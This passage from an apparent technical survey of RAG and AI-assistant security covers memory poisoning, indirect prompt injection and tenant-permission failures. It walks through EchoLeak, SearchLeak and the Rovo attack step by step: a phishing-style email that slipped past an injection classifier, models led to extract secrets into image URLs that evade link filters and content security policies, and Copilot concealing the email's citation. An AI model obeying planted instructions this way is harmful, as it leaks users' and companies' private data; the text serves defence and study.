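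Origin can also be a factor in ranking instead of a strict limit. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on his own company's memory product, using false statements that contained no instructions. When these statements made up 1.2% of the memory, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The product's content filter, which is good at catching hidden instructions, blocked none of the 360 false memories.

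The product ranks memories by similarity score and adds a bonus to those from trusted sources. At the default setting, the bonus could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but wording the false memories like the questions had raised their scores by 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. A larger bonus raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted memories were harmless. But when the true answers also came from untrusted sources, the search returned none of them for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places in the results for untrusted memories, but has not built this.

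### What to save, how long to keep it and who reviews it

Agents that save less are harder to poison. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) planted content in the web pages, emails and files read by two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, which ran the same model. OpenClaw, which is more selective about what it saves, saved the planted content in 34% of cases, and HERMES saved it in 67%. Once saved, the content influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% of the time in HERMES. HERMES puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Dash and colleagues recommend precise rules about what an agent may save, though an agent with stricter rules also learns less from its work.

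Expiry limits how long a planted preference can last, but it does little against MINJA, because the attacker can plant a record just before the victim asks. Sunil and colleagues tried a defence that gives each new record a trust score and lowers it with age. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the defence rejected all 23 records it evaluated, leaving the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records, 54 of them poisoned, and gave every one a perfect score. Neither run shows whether lowering scores with age helps, because the initial scoring had already failed.

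Review is most practical for personal assistants, whose saved preferences are often a short list of sentences. Microsoft advises users to read that list and delete anything they don't recognise. Doing this by hand is impractical for a shared memory of thousands of task records. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes a tool that traces a harmful action back to the stored memories that caused it, but someone has to notice the harm first.

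Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o check questions before the agent saved anything. When told to look for one patient's data being attributed to another, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 patient-swap attack questions but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. When told to flag any potential risk, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping attack questions, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about patients.

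## Planting instructions in retrieved text: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Unlike a false passage, which affects only questions on its own subject, a planted instruction can affect any question that retrieves it. If the application also reads private documents, the instruction can tell the model to send their contents to the attacker.

Retrieved text can act as a command because a request in an email reaches the model in the same stream of tokens as the user's question. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of this problem and named it indirect prompt injection. They described attackers who never use the application but plant text for it to retrieve, whereas earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They compared processing such text to running untrusted code.

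An attacker can put the text on a public web page, email it to someone whose assistant reads the mailbox, or trick a user into pasting it. The possible harms include stolen data, fraud, false summaries and worms, which are planted instructions that make an email assistant send copies of them to other people. Greshake and colleagues attacked Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. In one demonstration, Bing Chat followed text that was invisible to the person reading the web page. They also noticed that the model would work out the steps when an instruction stated only a goal. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they show that the attacks were possible but not how often they worked.

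Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace chat service, was an early case in a commercial product. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed that a member of a workspace could post an instruction in a public channel and obtain a secret from a private channel the member couldn't read. When a colleague asked Slack AI for the secret, the search returned both the secret and the instruction, and the assistant replied with a link that had the secret in its web address. The attacker needed an account in the workspace, and the colleague had to click the link. Slack patched the flaw and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

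### From an outside email to the attacker's server

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot found by Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security. The attacker did not need an account, and the victim did not have to click anything. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files, internal websites and chat history. Only employees can question it, but anyone can give it text to read by emailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker had to get past a different safeguard at almost every step.

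The first safeguard was a classifier meant to block emails containing planted instructions before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by wording its email as instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Ordinary office mail is full of requests to find, send and summarise things, so the email didn't stand out.

The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something else, such as leave of absence. The search returned part of the email along with the company's documents. The employee didn't have to open the email or know it had arrived. Document permissions gave no protection, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the documents.

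The model then treated the email's text as instructions. The text told it to pick out the most sensitive information in its context, so the attacker didn't need to know what the company's secrets were. Aim Labs calls this an LLM scope violation, meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. No safeguard at this point kept the untrusted text and trusted data apart. The attack could leak only what was already in the context, but that could include the whole chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved.

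The model put the secret information into a web address on the attacker's server. A server normally logs every address requested from it, so a request for that address would deliver the information to the attacker. Copilot's filter removed outside links from its answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing them in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, and the filter missed links written that way.

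A link would still have required a click, so Aim Labs had the model write the address as the location of an image, because browsers fetch images automatically. The last technical safeguard was a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but some of Microsoft's own services were, and a few of those would fetch another address on request. The first one Aim Labs found, in SharePoint, worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A second, in Microsoft Teams, didn't require an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

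Copilot normally cites its sources, which could have exposed the email. But the email asked its "recipient" not to mention it, giving compliance as the reason, and Copilot did not cite it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

### One long email for many questions

Ravia explains how Aim Labs made Copilot more likely to retrieve its email, on the assumption that Copilot searches a vector database. A short email has one embedding, and only questions with nearby embeddings will retrieve it, so the attacker has to hope that the employee asks about its subject. The search system splits a long email into chunks, each with its own embedding. Aim Labs divided its email into sections that looked like guides to different office topics, such as taking on new staff, common personnel questions and leave of absence.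 Every section contained the instructions, so any chunk that the search returned would include them.

In the toy index, a short email with one chunk at (1, 0) would score 0.80 against the train-fare question at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 against a question about lunch at (0, 1). A longer email might have three chunks, at (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). Its second chunk would score 0.99 against the train-fare question, ahead of the leave policy's 0.96, and its third would score 1.00 against the lunch question. Any question between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would score at least 0.92 against one of the three chunks.

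Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and no email could have an embedding close to that of every possible question. But employees at most companies ask about many of the same things, and an attacker only needs to cover those.

Aim Labs also considered a subtler method, which repeats the same text with random character changes so that each copy has a different embedding but the language model can still read it. In a test with an OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between two phrases on unrelated subjects. But the team would have needed to know which embedding model Copilot used to place the copies well.

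Ravia says the researchers did not know how Copilot's retrieval engine worked, or whether it used a vector database. Copilot retrieved the long email for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no success rate. Headings that name office topics would also help a keyword search find the email, so the result doesn't confirm the explanation based on embeddings.

### Repair and severity

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began partial repairs in the spring, fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and published its advisory on June 11, the same day Aim Labs disclosed the attack. Customers did not need to install anything. Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

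Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim Labs knew of none. EchoLeak is strong evidence that the whole chain worked in a widely used product, but it is not a case of actual theft. According to Ravia, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack before Microsoft fixed the flaw.

### A command in a link, a command in a file

Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, but a similar attack on Copilot worked a year later. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. The victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contains a search query for Copilot. Copilot follows the instructions in the query to search the mailbox, take a detail such as an email's subject line, and put it into the address of an image. A subject line alone can be valuable because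 some services put one-time login codes there.

Two safeguards failed after that. Copilot was supposed to wrap its output so that the browser would show any image code as plain text, but it did so only once the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The content security policy also failed because it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from other sites. Bing therefore delivered the data to the attacker's server, as Teams had.

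Retrieval brought the command to the model in EchoLeak, whereas in SearchLeak the command came in the link and retrieval supplied the private data. The attacker planted nothing in the mailbox or any other store, so checking documents would not have stopped SearchLeak. Labeling untrusted text would not have stopped it either, because Copilot received the command as the user's own request. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found on companies' websites delivered their instructions the same way. SearchLeak's severity score was 6.5, lower than EchoLeak's because it needed a click, although Microsoft's own rating system classed it as critical. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and found no evidence of malicious use.

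In the Atlassian Rovo case of 2026, the command came in a file the user uploaded. Rovo is an agent that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates the attack. A user uploads a guide found online that contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches for the tickets and related documents, adds their contents to an address on the attacker's site and opens that address with its web tool. It does not ask for approval, and a user who reopens the chat later sees only the suggested changes to the tickets.

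Rovo's tool makes the request, so limiting what the browser may load would not block this route. Turning off web search for the whole organisation didn't block it either, because that setting didn't disable the tool for opening pages. In the demonstration, the user uploaded the file, but PromptArmor says a support ticket or other outside content in the store would also work. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on May 23. More than two months later, it had received no substantive reply and Rovo was still vulnerable, so it published its findings.

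### Reaching the model and being obeyed

All these demonstrations succeeded, but planted text can reach a model without having any effect. Eric (2026), in *RAG 架構的攻擊面全解*, an article in a Taiwanese developer series on AI security, describes a small trial in August 2026 that measured separately whether planted text reached the model and whether it had an effect. The store held a refund policy and, in two of the three conditions, a second document with hostile instructions and a fake secret. The search ranked documents by how many words they shared with the question rather than by embeddings.

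Eric ran each condition five times with the model gemma4 on a local computer. With only the policy in the store, there were no planted instructions to follow. With both documents in the store and k = 1, the search returned only the policy, so the planted text never reached the model. With k = 2, the planted text reached the model all five times. The model answered the refund question correctly each time, never followed the instructions and never revealed the fake secret.

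Five runs with one hostile document can't show that a model is safe. A model that followed the planted instructions 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of ignoring them in all five runs. The trial is more useful for finding which step stopped an attack, which an operator can see by logging whether the planted text was in the store, the search results, the prompt and the answer.

The laboratories' published injection rates mostly cover the second stage, after the hostile text has reached the model. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model trained to attack them automatically. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures for its GPT-5.6 models, and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the October figure for GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic's figures below come from its June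 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model), as cited by the company blog Digital Applied (2026).

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI, indirect injection | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI, indirect injection | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, coding | 2.09% |
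| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, coding | 0.41% |

The two companies ran different tests, so the table doesn't show whose models are safer. In OpenAI's tests, injection through retrieved or tool-supplied text is clearly the harder problem. When the attacker was the user, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 0.01%. Anthropic reported in the same June card that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on the security company Gray Swan's injection benchmark.

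A rate of about 3% can still matter when a company asks many questions. If a planted email appeared in the results for a fifth of those questions and the model followed its instructions 2.87% of the time, the model would follow them about six times per 1,000 questions. Whether any data escaped would depend on what the application let the model do. As TechRepublic points out, OpenAI's percentages measure how often attempts succeeded in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

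### Marking, filtering and training

The first defence is to mark text from outside. Reddy and Gujral suggest putting outside emails between special tags and telling the model, in the system prompt, never to obey anything inside them. The model follows that rule only through learned behaviour, so they overstate what tags can do when they call this a hard separation that could have blocked EchoLeak. The application also has to remove any imitation tags from the email, or an attacker could use one to make the marked section appear to end early. Marking takes little effort and probably helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the text.

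Classifiers inspect text before the model reads it. Ravia attributes the failure of Microsoft's classifier partly to a lack of good training data, since an injection can use any subject, tone or language. A more basic difficulty is that "please send me the latest figures" may be a normal request or an attack, depending on who wrote it and who acts on it. A classifier strict enough to catch every such sentence would block much of a company's mail. The bypass worked, although Aim Security sells its own protection for AI applications and so has an interest in showing that existing protections fall short.

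Filters that look for known forms of attack are easier to build but also easier to evade. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft changed Copilot to strip images from outside content, along with links in the notation that its filter had overlooked. This closes the route that Aim Labs used. Reddy and Gujral warn that an attacker can also encode an instruction or word it more subtly.

Developers also train models to ignore commands in retrieved text, and the low rates in the table suggest that this works fairly well. It works less well against an attacker who keeps trying. VentureBeat describes tests that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By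 the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries. The actual rise was slower, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. In about a fifth of them, all 200 attempts failed. The average success rate doesn't show this difference. An attacker who finds one weak scenario can use it again, and sending another email costs almost nothing.

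Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, but the table's figures for two later models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, cover only coding. They come from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the text after failed attempts, with 200 attempts per scenario. They do not show how either model would perform in a graphical interface, where Opus 4.6 was much weaker, or in an assistant like Copilot, which reads a mailbox and private files together. An operator therefore needs to test its own application with repeated attempts.

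### Closing the way out

Marking, classifiers and training all reduce the chance that a model obeys a planted command. Another approach is to accept that it sometimes will and limit the damage. If the interface loads no outside images and shows no outside links, EchoLeak's method fails however persuasive the email is. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they don't depend on how the model interprets the text.

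Such limits have to be complete, and those in Copilot and Rovo weren't. The image policy that Ravia reproduces had about 30 different entries, and several covered a whole family of Microsoft addresses. A domain on such a list is safe only if none of its services will fetch other addresses on request. Bing was already on the list in 2025, a year before SearchLeak used it. Allowing images only from a server that can't forward requests would stop both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, whereas removing the faulty Teams service stops only EchoLeak.

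Agents need similar limits on their tools. PromptArmor traces the Rovo flaw to a tool that would open any address the model had composed. A stricter tool would open only addresses typed by the user or returned by a trusted search, so the model couldn't add a document's contents to the address. The application could also ask the user before contacting an unfamiliar site, but that would slow routine work, and users who see the question often may stop reading it.

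In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) makes a general case for controls outside the model. He argues that a model with a modest weakness can do great damage if the surrounding software gives it too much authority, while a compromised model on an isolated computer cannot send anything out. He adds that scanning prompts leaves some routes open, because planted text can also enter through memory, tools or other agents. Matsuoka studies hidden instructions that damage many systems at once, which is a broader danger than EchoLeak, and he found no public record of that complete scenario, but his argument about authority also applies to a single mailbox.

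### Keeping outside text away from private data

EchoLeak also depended on an outside email and internal documents being in the same context. Reddy and Gujral recommend never combining the two in one prompt. They say Microsoft reportedly introduced options that stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. If Copilot excludes the email, the email's instructions cannot reach a context that holds company secrets.

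The drawback is that some questions need both. An employee who asks whether a supplier's offer matches the contract needs the supplier's email and the company's file. One compromise is to have a first model call read the email without access to private data or tools, and return only a price and a delivery date. The program checks that these are a number and a date, then passes them to a second call that can read the contract. The supplier could still lie about the price, but an instruction in the email would not reach the second call. This works much better for questions with short, predictable answers than for requests to summarise a long correspondence.

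Separation would not have stopped SearchLeak, because its command arrived as the user's query. To counter that kind of attack, Copilot could display the query from a link and wait for the user to submit it, although many users would probably submit it without reading it closely.

Separating trusted from untrusted text also depends on accurate records of where each text came from. If an employee copies a supplier's email into a Confluence page, the search system may index the page as an internal document written by that employee, and any instruction in the email would then be treated as trusted.

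## Keeping users to the documents they may read: two tenants in one index

EchoLeak could expose only documents that the employee was already allowed to read. If an application handles permissions badly, an employee can receive another company's documents by asking an ordinary question, without anyone planting an instruction.

Suppose a software firm runs one assistant for two client companies (the tenants) and keeps both companies' chunks in a single vector database index. The application connects to the database through its own login, called a service account, which can read every chunk because it serves both companies. When an employee of one company asks a question, the database receives the request from the service account, not the employee, so it searches both companies' chunks unless the application adds a condition that excludes the other company's.

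This is a case of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. A deputy is a program that acts for people who have less authority than it does. In Hardy's example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to RAG assistants, which can read far more than most of their users can.

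A more recent example comes from 大魔術熊貓工程師 (2026), an engineer who writes for the Taiwanese site iThome. *Day 11｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰* describes a manager, Bob, who asks an agent to approve an expense claim. The software checks that managers may approve expenses but not that this claim comes from Bob's company, so Bob approves another company's claim. The service has the right to reach the record, but the software needs to check separately whether Bob has the right to act on it.

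A search can return another company's data to a user who wasn't looking for it. In an example from *Day 07｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰* (2026), part of the same series, an employee asks for a summary of her own company's expense policy, and an unfiltered search returns another company's private document as the third result. *Securing the Agent* (2026) found that searches without a permission check leaked data across tenants in 98% to 100% of probes. Such high rates are unsurprising, because companies write similar policies and the search ranks documents only by similarity.

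### Three ways past the tenant check

*Day 15｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰* (2026) demonstrates three faults using two invented companies, bamboo-hq and moon-rabbit-lab. Alice, who works for bamboo-hq, should not see moon-rabbit-lab's purchasing policy, which requires two managers to review each new supplier. The data is synthetic and the search is a small local program, so the faults are in the application logic, not in Microsoft's search service.

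In the first fault, the search relies on a tenant name supplied in the request. Alice asks for moon-rabbit-lab's expense policy, the application turns her question into a search covering all tenants, and the search returns the private document. To fix this, the server itself adds the tenant condition to the search, using the tenant from Alice's verified login. Nothing in the request can change which field the condition tests or how it tests it. The server also escapes any quotation marks in the tenant's name, because an unescaped one could end the name early and turn the rest of it into a new condition.

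*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tested this approach in a deployed system. The server refused requests that identified the user only in a forwarding header, which a caller can set to anything, and requests whose signed login details had been altered. The researchers then queried every tenant table using the permissions of one real account that covered several tenants, and no query returned data outside those permissions. An account with no permissions got no rows and an unrelated account got only its own, so the filter was not just blocking everything. One account is a small sample, but an analysis of the code also found no tool that could bypass the filter to reach the database.

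The second fault is in the cache, where the application saves search results to reuse when the same question comes up again. The demonstration stores each result under the text of the question alone. Mallory, who belongs to a different tenant from Alice, searches for moon-rabbit-lab's purchasing rules, and the application saves the result. When Alice sends the same query, she gets the private document from the cache, even if the tenant filter now works, because the application never runs the filter on cached results.

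The repaired cache stores each result under the tenant, the user and the question, kept as three separate fields. If it joined them with colons, user "b:c" of tenant "a" and user "c" of tenant "a:b" would share an entry whenever they asked the same question. The application also treats a saved result as a list of document numbers and checks permission for each document again before using it, because Alice's rights may have changed since the first search. Two colleagues who ask the same question no longer share a result, which makes the cache less useful.

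The third fault occurs when an application fetches a document by its number, without a search. Applications often do this, for instance when a user clicks on a citation. In the demonstration, the fetch function returns any document whose number it receives, so Alice can read the private policy directly. Making the numbers hard to guess is poor protection, because they appear in citations, browser histories and logs. Web developers call this fault broken object-level authorization. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) tests for it with data in which different tenants reuse the same document numbers, so a number alone does not identify one document. An application can fix the fault by comparing the document's tenant with the user's on every fetch.

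The demonstration adds a last check just before the text reaches the model. This is only a backstop, because by then a forbidden chunk may already have passed through a reranker or into a log. As 大魔術熊貓工程師 points out, a team can fix its main search and still leave gaps in the code that restores old conversations, expands citations or preloads results. The tests also confirm that Alice still gets her own company's policy, because otherwise a system that returned nothing to anyone would pass.

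Microsoft's tools do not add the tenant filter automatically. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, access to a project is separate from access to the search index connected to it, according to 大魔術熊貓工程師, who draws on the company's documentation. Restricting who can enter the project does not add a filter to searches of the index.

### Filtering before, during or after the search

An application can apply the permission condition before, during or after the search. Suppose a second company has uploaded its own policies to the toy index, and they match the train-fare question better than the first company's.

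| Chunk | Owner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses policy | Second company | 1.00 |
| Leave policy | Second company | 0.98 |
| Leave policy | First company | 0.96 |
| Expenses policy | First company | 0.80 |

With k = 2 and no filter, an employee of the first company gets both of the second company's policies. If the application removes forbidden chunks after the search, the employee gets nothing, although a good answer ranked third. If the database excludes them before the search, the employee gets the first company's two policies.

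The loss can be severe when a user is allowed to read only a small part of the store. If that part is 1% of the chunks and permission is unrelated to similarity, filtering the top 10 after the search leaves 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 chunks on average. It leaves none for about 90% of questions (0.99 to the tenth power). The search would have to fetch 1,000 chunks to leave ten on average. The real loss is often smaller, because people tend to ask about their own department's work and are allowed to read those files, but it can also be larger, as the table shows.

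Late filtering is also a security risk, because the forbidden chunks have already left the database. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, concludes that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. In the studies it cites, rules enforced inside the database stopped all cross-tenant leaks. Filters that judge confidentiality from the wording of a question are less dependable. When users did not name the project they were asking about, one such filter caught only 74.35% of the cases it should have.

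Filtering first is simple when the user may read only a small part of the collection. If a user may read 10,000 chunks out of a million, the database can ignore its index and score all 10,000. At the speed Malkov and Yashunin measured for exhaustive search, that takes about a millisecond with short vectors. If the user may read half of a large collection, the database still needs an index.

Filtering during the search causes problems in a graph index such as HNSW, which searches by moving from one chunk to a linked neighbour. Suppose each chunk links to 16 others and the user may read a random 1% of all chunks. A chunk then has 0.16 permitted neighbours on average, so a search that can move only through permitted chunks gets stuck almost immediately. The search can instead pass through forbidden chunks without returning them. This keeps the graph connected, but the search examines about 100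 chunks for each one it can return, and its list of candidates fills up with chunks the user may not read. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) identifies this wasted work as the main weakness of a single filtered index when a role can read very little.

### What separate indexes cost

Giving each tenant its own index avoids these problems. As long as the application opens the right index, the user is allowed to read every chunk in the graph, and a forgotten filter no longer exposes another company's files. This suits two companies that share no documents, but it works less well inside a single company, where many groups may read the same files.

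*HONEYBEE* (2025) measures storage overhead as the number of stored vectors divided by the number needed to store every document once. If three departments each have 1,000 private chunks and share another 7,000, a single index holds 10,000 vectors. Separate indexes for each department hold 24,000 in total, a ratio of 2.4. Each additional department would add another copy of the 7,000 shared chunks, and every change to a shared document would have to be made in every index.

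HONEYBEE is a compromise that uses several overlapping partial indexes. It starts from large groups of roles and splits them when the predicted gain in speed justifies the extra storage, subject to a minimum recall. The best arrangement is too hard to compute when there are many roles, so it finds a good one instead. VEDA, introduced in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, can also merge groups and copy vectors between them, which allows arrangements that splitting alone cannot produce. Both systems have to predict who will search for what, and an arrangement that fits today's roles may fit badly after a reorganisation.

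Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) argue in *Beyond Similarity Search* that the usual combination of a vector database, a separate metadata database and a cache causes leaks because permissions and vectors are stored separately. They instead put everything into PostgreSQL, a conventional database, with an extension that adds HNSW vector search. In their tests on 50,000 documents, searches restricted to one tenant took 74% less time, and no data crossed between tenants. A permission check therefore doesn't have to slow a system down. But a database could almost search a collection that small exhaustively, so the test provides little evidence of how the design would perform with hundreds of millions of chunks.

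The choice also affects how much damage one mistake can do. TechTarget's *CISO's guide to vector database security* notes that a central database makes it easier to apply the same rules everywhere but concentrates valuable data in one place. Separate databases for each application isolate data better, but a company with dozens of them may protect some badly.

### Copied permissions and deleted documents

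A correct filter still gives wrong results if the permissions in the index are out of date. The original permissions are usually kept in another system, such as SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing files. The indexing program copies each file's text and its access list. If someone later moves the file to a restricted folder, removes a colleague from its readers or deletes it, the index is wrong until the next update. Moving a file may not change its contents, so a program that looks only for edited files could miss the new restriction.

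RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured this delay in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024. They filled a SharePoint drive with test documents, deleted information from it and kept asking Copilot the same question until the answer changed. Copilot kept using a genuine document for about 164 seconds after they deleted it. When they deleted only a passage from a document, it still appeared in answers for about 183 seconds. For up to 143 seconds, Copilot could also write the deleted passage into a new document. The new document has its own permissions and stays in the drive after the index reflects the deletion.

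The delay matters most after a brief mistake. Suppose a manager shares a confidential file with the wrong person and withdraws access before that person opens it. The manager would reasonably conclude that nothing leaked, but if the index was updated while the file was shared, the person could still get its contents by asking Copilot. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this case, but the times they report are for deleted information, not withdrawn permissions. The delays may also be longer in large collections. One document planted among 100 related documents took 74 seconds to affect Copilot's answers, while 50 planted among 500 took 406 seconds.

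Much of their study concerns planted instructions. A false sales report containing a statement that it overrode all other documents made Copilot ignore the genuine one. When the false report also contained a statement that it was confidential, Copilot refused to discuss the sales figures at all, even though the person asking was allowed to read the genuine report. The model had treated a sentence in a document as an access rule. Software needs to enforce access rules before the model reads anything.

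An operator can shorten the delay by having the file system report every permission change immediately. It can also store the names of permitted groups with each chunk and look up the user's current groups for each question, so that removing someone from a group takes effect at once. For sensitive material, the application can check permissions in the original file system for each of the few documents it is about to use. This is slower, but it catches changes that have not reached the index. The single database that Budigi and Sirigiri propose removes the delay between text and permissions inside that database, but not the delay in copying permissions from SharePoint.

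According to TechTarget, correcting or deleting a source document also means correcting or deleting its vectors, indexes, caches and backups, among other things. These measures don't protect documents that a company has also used to train a model, because the model's parameters have no access list. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a Microsoft study, demonstrates attacks that extract sensitive data from assistants that lack access control in training as well as in retrieval.

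### From a permitted chunk to a forbidden one

Some systems follow the vector search with a second step that can return chunks the search's filter excluded. These systems keep a knowledge graph, which links each chunk to the people, companies and products it mentions. After the vector search, the system follows those links from the chunks it found to others that mention the same names. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents.

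*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) shows how graph links cross tenant boundaries. An engineer at one company asks which infrastructure a login service depends on. The vector search applies the tenant filter and returns only documents from the engineer's company, one of which mentions a supplier called CloudCorp. The graph has a single entry for CloudCorp, and that entry belongs to no tenant. The system follows a link from it to another company's confidential report on a security incident and adds the report to the context.

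Thornton tested this on invented company documents, on emails from the failed energy company Enron and on annual reports from 20 US-listed companies. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one forbidden item reached the context.

| Collection | Vector search only | With graph | Forbidden items per question, with graph | With graph and a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company documents | 0% | 95.4% | 16.0 | 0% |
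| Enron emails | 0% | 69.5% | 7.1 | 0% |
| Annual reports | 0% | 8.5% | 0.4 | 0% |

The figure for the invented documents comes from 350 ordinary questions, with no planted text. Attackers who added 9 to 20 chunks raised the rate to 100% in small tests, but it was already high without them. In about half of the leaking questions, the link was something other than shared suppliers or staff, such as a date, a sum of money or a general term. Removing well-known shared names from the graph would therefore not fix the problem.

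In Thornton's tests, checking permissions again after the graph step stopped every leak and added less than a millisecond. The program compares the tenant and confidentiality level of every item it has reached with the user's, and drops those that don't match. The average context for ordinary questions on the invented documents shrank from 110 items to 56, still far more than the 10 that vector search supplied alone. But the check also removes some useful information. Entries for shared names have no tenant, so they are dropped too, along with harmless facts such as which services use CloudCorp.

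The check depends on accurate labels. Random errors in up to 5% of the confidentiality labels caused no leaks, mainly because the tenant labels were still correct. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that defences of this kind remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are wrong. The two real collections also contained no actual secrets. Thornton treated Enron's departments as tenants and assigned confidentiality by keyword, and the annual reports are public. The results are strong evidence that ordinary business text contains such links, but a particular company's leak rate could fall anywhere in this wide range.

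Few researchers work on this kind of enforcement. Xu and colleagues surveyed 56 defence papers and placed 19 under access control and confidentiality, but they described only two of those, Thornton's and one called AC-RAG, as enforcing authorization. Most of the others are about hiding or encrypting data, or limiting what someone can infer from answers.

### Files that were open to everyone

In all the failures above, a user receives text that the original system would not have shown them. An assistant can also reveal a secret while every control works as designed, because someone gave too many people access to the file. This is called oversharing. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) reports that security experts nonetheless consider the risk real. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but those permissions can be broad.

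A list of planned redundancies could sit for years in a folder that the whole company can open, and few people would find it because they would have to know where to look. An assistant that searches by meaning can find the list when someone asks whether their team is safe, even though the folder's permissions have not changed.

The two problems need different fixes. If an employee can open the cited file directly, the assistant's filter worked, and the company has to correct the file's permissions. A better filter wouldn't help, because it would enforce the same mistaken access list. If the employee can't open the file, the fault is in the application or its copy of the permissions.

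Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that labelling a file "Highly Confidential" does not in itself stop Copilot from reading it. Whether Copilot can read the file depends on the usage rights the label grants and on whether the company has a separate rule that blocks Copilot from processing files with that label. Even with such a rule, citations and file titles can reveal information, and users can upload a file into the prompt themselves.

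Reviewing the permissions of millions of files takes a long time, so before launch a company can start by using an ordinary employee's account to ask the assistant about salaries, redundancies and legal disputes. It can then check who can open each file the assistant cites.

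## Drawing out a private knowledge base through its answers: the datastore extraction experiments

A permission filter blocks documents a user may not read, but it doesn't stop the user from copying the documents behind the assistant's answers. A software vendor, for example, might sell answers drawn from its repair notes without selling the notes themselves. A subscriber who collects enough answers could rebuild much of the collection and run a rival service. Researchers call this datastore extraction. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions and reads the replies, without planting any documents or seeing the database or its embeddings.

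RAG carries this risk because a chunk can affect an answer only if its text is in the model's context, and a model can repeat whatever is in its context. To say how many days of leave an employee gets, the model already has to copy a number from the leave policy. It can copy the whole policy with the same ability if someone asks and it complies. The developer can tell the model not to repeat its documents, but following that instruction is again only a learned tendency.

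### Asking the model to repeat what it has read

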